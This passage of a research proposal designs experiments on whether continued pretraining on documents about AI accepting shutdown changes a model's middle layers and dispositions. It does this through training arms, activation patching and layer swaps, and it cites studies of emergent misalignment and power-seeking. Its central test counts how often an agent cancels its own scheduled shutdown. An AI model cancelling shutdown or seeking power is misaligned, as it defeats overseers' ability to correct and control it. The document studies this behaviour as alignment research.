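To settle the question, researchers would have to measure a model's middle layers and its dispositions in the same continued-pretraining runs. A search found no study that does this. The closest was Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which used chat fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining.

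Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then measured how far each model's activations at one middle layer had moved along trait directions, and asked each model questions unrelated to medicine. In Llama, the internal and behavioural changes grew together. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen's activations moved 71% as far towards power-seeking as when all were harmful, but its answers about its own interests hardly changed. Qwen can reason before it answers, and when Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice.

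Behavioural tests alone could therefore have missed the change. A similar study of continued pretraining would need to use different training arms and intervene on the layers as well as measure them.

### Five training arms

Every arm would start from the same base model and train on one billion tokens, half of them repeated from the earlier training mix. The other half, and the layers free to change, would differ:

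1. Value-laden: documents in which AI systems accept shutdown and explain why, with every layer trained.
2. Neutral: documents of the same length, genre and style without that content, with every layer trained.
3. New language: ordinary text in a language the model barely knows, with every layer trained.
4. Frozen-middle: the value-laden documents, with the middle layers fixed.
5. Middle-only: the value-laden documents, with only the middle layers trained.

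The base model should be multilingual, since step 1 of the argument is about a space that languages share. Apertus-8B would work because it has public checkpoints and researchers have already extracted persona vectors from it.

*Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026) shows why the neutral arm matters. Northen and Wang continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on documented cases of how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another. Their control corpus had the same number of documents, with similar lengths and styles of reasoning, but no living systems. In 40 scenarios that tempted the model to sacrifice one party, it found the option that protected everyone 55% of the time before this training, 83% after the ecological corpus and 43% after the control. Careful writing about decisions evidently wasn't enough to produce the improvement. In the shutdown study, neutral documents might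 describe engineers deciding when to retire an old pump.

The new-language arm recreates the conditions in which step 2 has the most support. It shows how much the middle layers change when developers would normally call them stable. If the middle layers change no more than that in the value-laden arm, but the model trained in that arm behaves differently on unfamiliar tasks, the argument fails even by its own standard of stability.

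Owodunni and Kumar (2025) provide a precedent for the frozen-middle arm in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each. Their method, LayRA, applies LoRA only to the first ten and last two of the model's 32 layers, and keeps the 20 layers between fixed. It also trains the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix. With LayRA, the model learned the new languages about as well as it did with LoRA on every layer, and forgot less of the old ones.

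However, freezing the middle layers did not guarantee stable behaviour. When Owodunni and Kumar fully trained only the first and last layers, the embeddings and the output matrix, the model still forgot a significant amount.

Northen and Wang came close to testing whether training can change a model's values while its middle layers stay frozen. In one mixture-of-experts model, they trained the attention in all 48 layers but the experts in only the first 16 or the last 16. Under the heaviest pressure, harmful choices fell from 77% to 23% when they trained the early experts and to 27% when they trained the late ones. Both drops happened without any change to the middle experts, but the attention in the middle layers could still change.

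Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the middle-only arm in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They applied LoRA to different fifths of OLMo2-7B's layers while keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The model scored 37.5% on a maths benchmark when they trained only the upper-middle fifth, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to every layer.

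A model with fewer trainable layers may learn less from the documents, so researchers should compare the arms both after equal numbers of training tokens and when they predict unseen value-laden documents equally well. If the frozen-middle model then has a broad new disposition, such a disposition can appear without changes to the middle-layer weights. That wouldn't show where the change lies in the ordinary value-laden arm, because training may produce the disposition differently when the middle layers are frozen.

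### Measuring the middle layers

The internal measurements should use prompts on which the model has to decide something, in several languages and unlike the training documents. For each arm, researchers would calculate the mean shift $\bar\delta$ from the original model's activations. They would then take a value direction $v$ from the original model and compare the shifts along it:

$$s_{\text{arm}}=\bar\delta_{\text{arm}}\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad \text{effect}=s_{\text{value-laden}}-s_{\text{neutral}}$$

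*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses the same kind of projection to study emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5. Subtracting the neutral arm is essential because, without a matched control, a team could easily mistake the ordinary effects of training for a change in values. In Kaplan's Qwen models, training on correct medical advice caused a shift in the power-seeking measure about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content, although the correct advice did not make the model behave any worse.

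A large shift may also have little influence on behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, the features whose activation had shifted most were no better at producing misalignment when the researchers steered with them. Patching would test for causation. For each prompt, researchers run both models and set the trained model's activation $h'$ along the unit vector $\hat v=v/\lVert v\rVert$ back to its level in the original activation $h$:

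$$h'\leftarrow h'-\big[(h'-h)\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

If removing the shift along $v$ from the model after continued pretraining makes the agent cancel its shutdown as often as it did before that training, the shift was at least part of the cause of the change. Researchers should also add the shift to the original model, and repeat both tests with random directions.

Researchers would test whether continued pretraining reshapes the concept space by extracting the value directions again from each trained model and comparing them with the originals. They would also examine how the model represents shutdown in texts that don't involve AI. Comparing two neutral training runs with different random seeds would show how much difference to expect by chance.

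### Testing for a disposition

The held-out questions should cover topics beyond AI safety, and some tests should require the model to act. The central test would be the scheduled shutdown on the server.

The result could depend on how much pressure the models are under. Northen and Wang had Qwen3.6-27B play a risk analyst reviewing building projects. The descriptions never named the ecological harm, so a dune was described only as a row of grassy sand hills. Without pressure, the original model declined 99% of the harmful projects and the further-trained model declined 74%. When approved financing was the only measure of success and the instructions included a threat of decommissioning, the original model declined 16% and the further-trained model declined 72%. Testing only without pressure would have suggested that the training made the model less careful.

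The test format also matters. After the same kind of training, Llama-3.3-70B went from 70 harmful choices in 300 decisions to none when it could divide a quota freely. But when it had to choose from a fixed list under heavy pressure, it still chose a harmful option 64% of the time. The shutdown study should therefore use open-ended tasks, fixed choices and several levels of pressure. After post-training, it should test models that can reason both with reasoning on and with it off.

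Researchers should also vary the role the model plays during testing, because a shift that appears only in the training role would be a surface change. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained only as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they were tested with no system prompt or as a standard assistant, 44–88% of the shift in belief remained.

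Each arm then goes through identical post-training and takes all the tests again. The choice of post-training can affect the results. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a midtrained model scored 60% for compassion towards animals on English questions. It scored 65% after fine-tuning on code, which was not a significant change, but 36% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness. If the study used just one kind of post-training, we might learn more about that post-training than about how deep the original change was.

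### The two-way swap

The swap asks whether the trained middle layers are needed for the new disposition, and whether they are enough to produce it. Write $b_{\text{early,mid,late}}$ for how often the agent cancels its shutdown, with 0 for a block of original layers and 1 for a trained block. The original model is $b_{000}$ and the trained one $b_{111}$. Researchers build two hybrids:

1. Put the original middle layers into the trained model, which gives $b_{101}$.
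2. Put the trained middle layers into the original model, which gives $b_{010}$.

They then calculate how much of the change each swap removes or creates:

$$R_{\text{remove}}=\frac{b_{101}-b_{111}}{b_{000}-b_{111}},\qquad R_{\text{create}}=\frac{b_{000}-b_{010}}{b_{000}-b_{111}}$$

Suppose the original agent cancels 40% of shutdowns and the trained one 10%. If restoring the original middle layers in the trained agent raises its rate to 34%, the swap has undone 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the change. If putting the trained middle layers into the original agent lowers its rate to 16%, that swap has reproduced 80% of the change. Together, these results would mean that most of the change lies in the middle weights. If the first swap undid most of the change but the second reproduced little of it, the trained middle layers would matter, but their effect would also depend on changes elsewhere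 in the model.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran a similar experiment on a different tendency. Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, and Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B did this more after the last stage of post-training. For each model, the team ran the versions from before and after that stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This closed 61–73% of the gap between the versions in both directions. The team swapped attention patterns, not whole layers, but the result shows that a two-way swap can trace a tendency as well as an ability.

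A swap could mislead mainly through a mismatch between layers. The original middle layers were trained on vectors from the original early layers. If the trained early layers produce slightly different vectors, the hybrid may process the shutdown notice incorrectly and lose the new disposition for that reason. It would then look as though the disposition had been in the middle layers.

The best safeguard is to train the value-laden arm twice, with different seeds, and put the second run's middle layers into the first run's model. These layers have had the value training, but they weren't trained with the layers now around them. If the agent still cancels about 10% of shutdowns, mismatch alone doesn't remove the disposition. If the rate rises to 35%, the original result means very little. Layers from two runs on the same documents may fit together better than layers from a trained model and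 its original, so researchers should also check that both hybrids predict ordinary text about equally well.

The control for the reverse swap is to put the neutral arm's middle layers into the original model. This disturbs the model in a similar way without adding the values, so the agent should still cancel about 40% of shutdowns.

Researchers also need to know whether the middle layers are special. Gupta and colleagues compared their middle layers with random sets of six layers, and in Tulu some of these sets moved behaviour just as much. Those sets included layer 17, which held an important attention head. When the team excluded such layers, none of 20 new random sets in either model closed as much as 30% of the gap. A more systematic check is to move a block of fixed width through the whole network, as *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) does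 in steps of two layers when grafting weights from a reasoning model.

Hybrids of closely related models usually still work. When Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between OLMo2-13B and its fine-tuned version, the exchanges they give as examples changed a general knowledge score by at most 0.3 percentage points. On conduct, which is more relevant here, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that replacing the contributions of a few attention heads with those of the base model reduced misalignment much more than random replacements in the same layers, without making the answers less coherent. The same replacement hardly affected a model fine-tuned on harmless medical text.

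### What each kind of change predicts

The table gives the expected differences between the value-laden and neutral arms. "Unfamiliar" means unlike the training documents.

| Measure | Surface change | Re-weighting | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on unfamiliar decisions | None | Clear | Clear |
| Projection on original value directions | Unchanged | Changed | May change |
| Value directions extracted again | Same | Same | Different |
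| Shutdown in texts without an AI | Same form | Same form | Different form |
| Patching the old projection back in | No effect on unfamiliar tasks | Old conduct returns | Old conduct returns partly at most |
| Held-out topics | Old conduct | New conduct | New conduct |
| Open-ended and multi-step tasks | Old conduct | New conduct | New conduct |
| Other languages | Old conduct | New conduct where the same concepts become active | New conduct where the language uses the altered concepts |
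| After identical post-training | Old conduct on unfamiliar tasks | New conduct, perhaps weaker | New conduct, perhaps weaker |
| Original middle layers in trained model | No broad change to remove | Old conduct returns, unless the early layers cause the shift | Old conduct returns, perhaps with lost ability |
| Trained middle layers in original model | No broad change | New conduct, unless the early layers cause the shift | New conduct, perhaps weak or erratic |

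New behavior on unfamiliar tasks would refute the surface account, provided the neutral arm didn't show the same behavior and the difference between the arms was larger than the variation between seeds. A change in behavior on the server task would be much stronger evidence than a change in answers to multiple-choice questions about AI.

It would be evidence against re-weighting if the new behavior remained after researchers reversed the shift along the original directions. They might have chosen the wrong directions, though, so they should try removing the entire mean shift before rejecting re-weighting. Reshaping would fail as an explanation if the newly extracted directions, and the representation of shutdown in ordinary texts, differed no more than they do between two neutral runs. Both changes can also occur together.

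If continued pretraining broadly changed how the late layers respond to the same concepts, the behavioural rows would show new behaviour while the internal rows stayed the same. Swapping the late layers would then transfer the new behaviour. This would be the clearest counterexample to the argument, because the model would have a new disposition despite its stable concept space.

The result that would best support the claim is a value-laden model that talks differently on prompts like its training text and otherwise matches the neutral model. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that the two match. For each null result, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, which shows how large a change the test could have missed. The team should decide in advance what range it would accept. A five-point change might be tolerable on a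 personality questionnaire but far too large for how often an agent cancels its shutdown.

### Cost, and a first test without training

Five arms with three seeds each would take about 2,700 H100 hours, or $5,500 at $2 an hour, not counting preference training, evaluation or writing the neutral documents. That is less than a seventh of the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs, which took about 20,000 H100 hours for 550 billion tokens. At that rate, one billion tokens takes roughly 36 hours, so 15 runs of one billion tokens each would take about 545 hours. Post-training would take more, because their example-answer stage alone used about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 145 hours per run and 2,200 for all 15.

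A first test needs no training, because Tice and colleagues released their models for this kind of comparison. A team could take the two models that continued pretraining, one on aligned documents and the other on misaligned documents, swap their middle layers to make two hybrids, and ask each hybrid the existing questions. Each hybrid would get 33,392 short prompts, covering every question format.

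These models have no repeat seeds, but another released model, which saw the aligned documents during midtraining, could be used in a substitute for the mismatch control. It split off from the others before 50 billion tokens of midtraining, so its middle layers should fit the further-trained model worse than the misaligned model's do. If its middle layers still keep misaligned choices low, mismatch is an unlikely explanation for the main result.

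The main experiments of Tice and colleagues do not include a model given continued pretraining on neutral text alone, so this comparison can't show how much either model changed because of its values. A neutral run would take another 36 hours. The models were trained in English and are too weak for realistic agent tasks, so this first test could locate the change but not show whether it appears in Korean or on the server.

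### Seeds, dose and size

Asking more questions cannot compensate for having too few training runs. If repeated runs of an arm differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each arm has $R$ runs, the smallest difference that a comparison would detect about 80% of the time is at least

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs per arm, this is 4.6 points, no matter how many questions the models answer. The true figure is somewhat higher, because three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. Internal measurements need repeat runs too. In Kaplan's Qwen models, two seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the sample of prompts made a difference of only 1–3%.

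The experiment should also vary the value-laden share of the billion tokens from zero to half, with neutral documents making up the rest. Testing several shares would show whether the internal shift appears before the behaviour changes, as it did in Kaplan's reasoning model. The smallest nonzero share should be very low, since Northen and Wang changed the behaviour of models with up to 70 billion parameters using a training mix of only 12 million tokens.

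Researchers should then repeat the experiment on a larger model that can carry out the server task reliably. If compute scales with parameters as well as tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 170 hours, so 15 runs would cost about $5,000 before post-training. Comparing sizes would also help show whether the sharing between languages weakens as models grow, which would change how to interpret the other-language tests.

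These experiments would leave some doubts. A value might be spread over many unmeasured directions, so it could shift even if the middle layer appeared unchanged. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, and although answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, Kaplan could not rule out an effect. No affordable version of the study would include the reinforcement learning that commercial developers apply after pretraining, which might erase or strengthen the new disposition.
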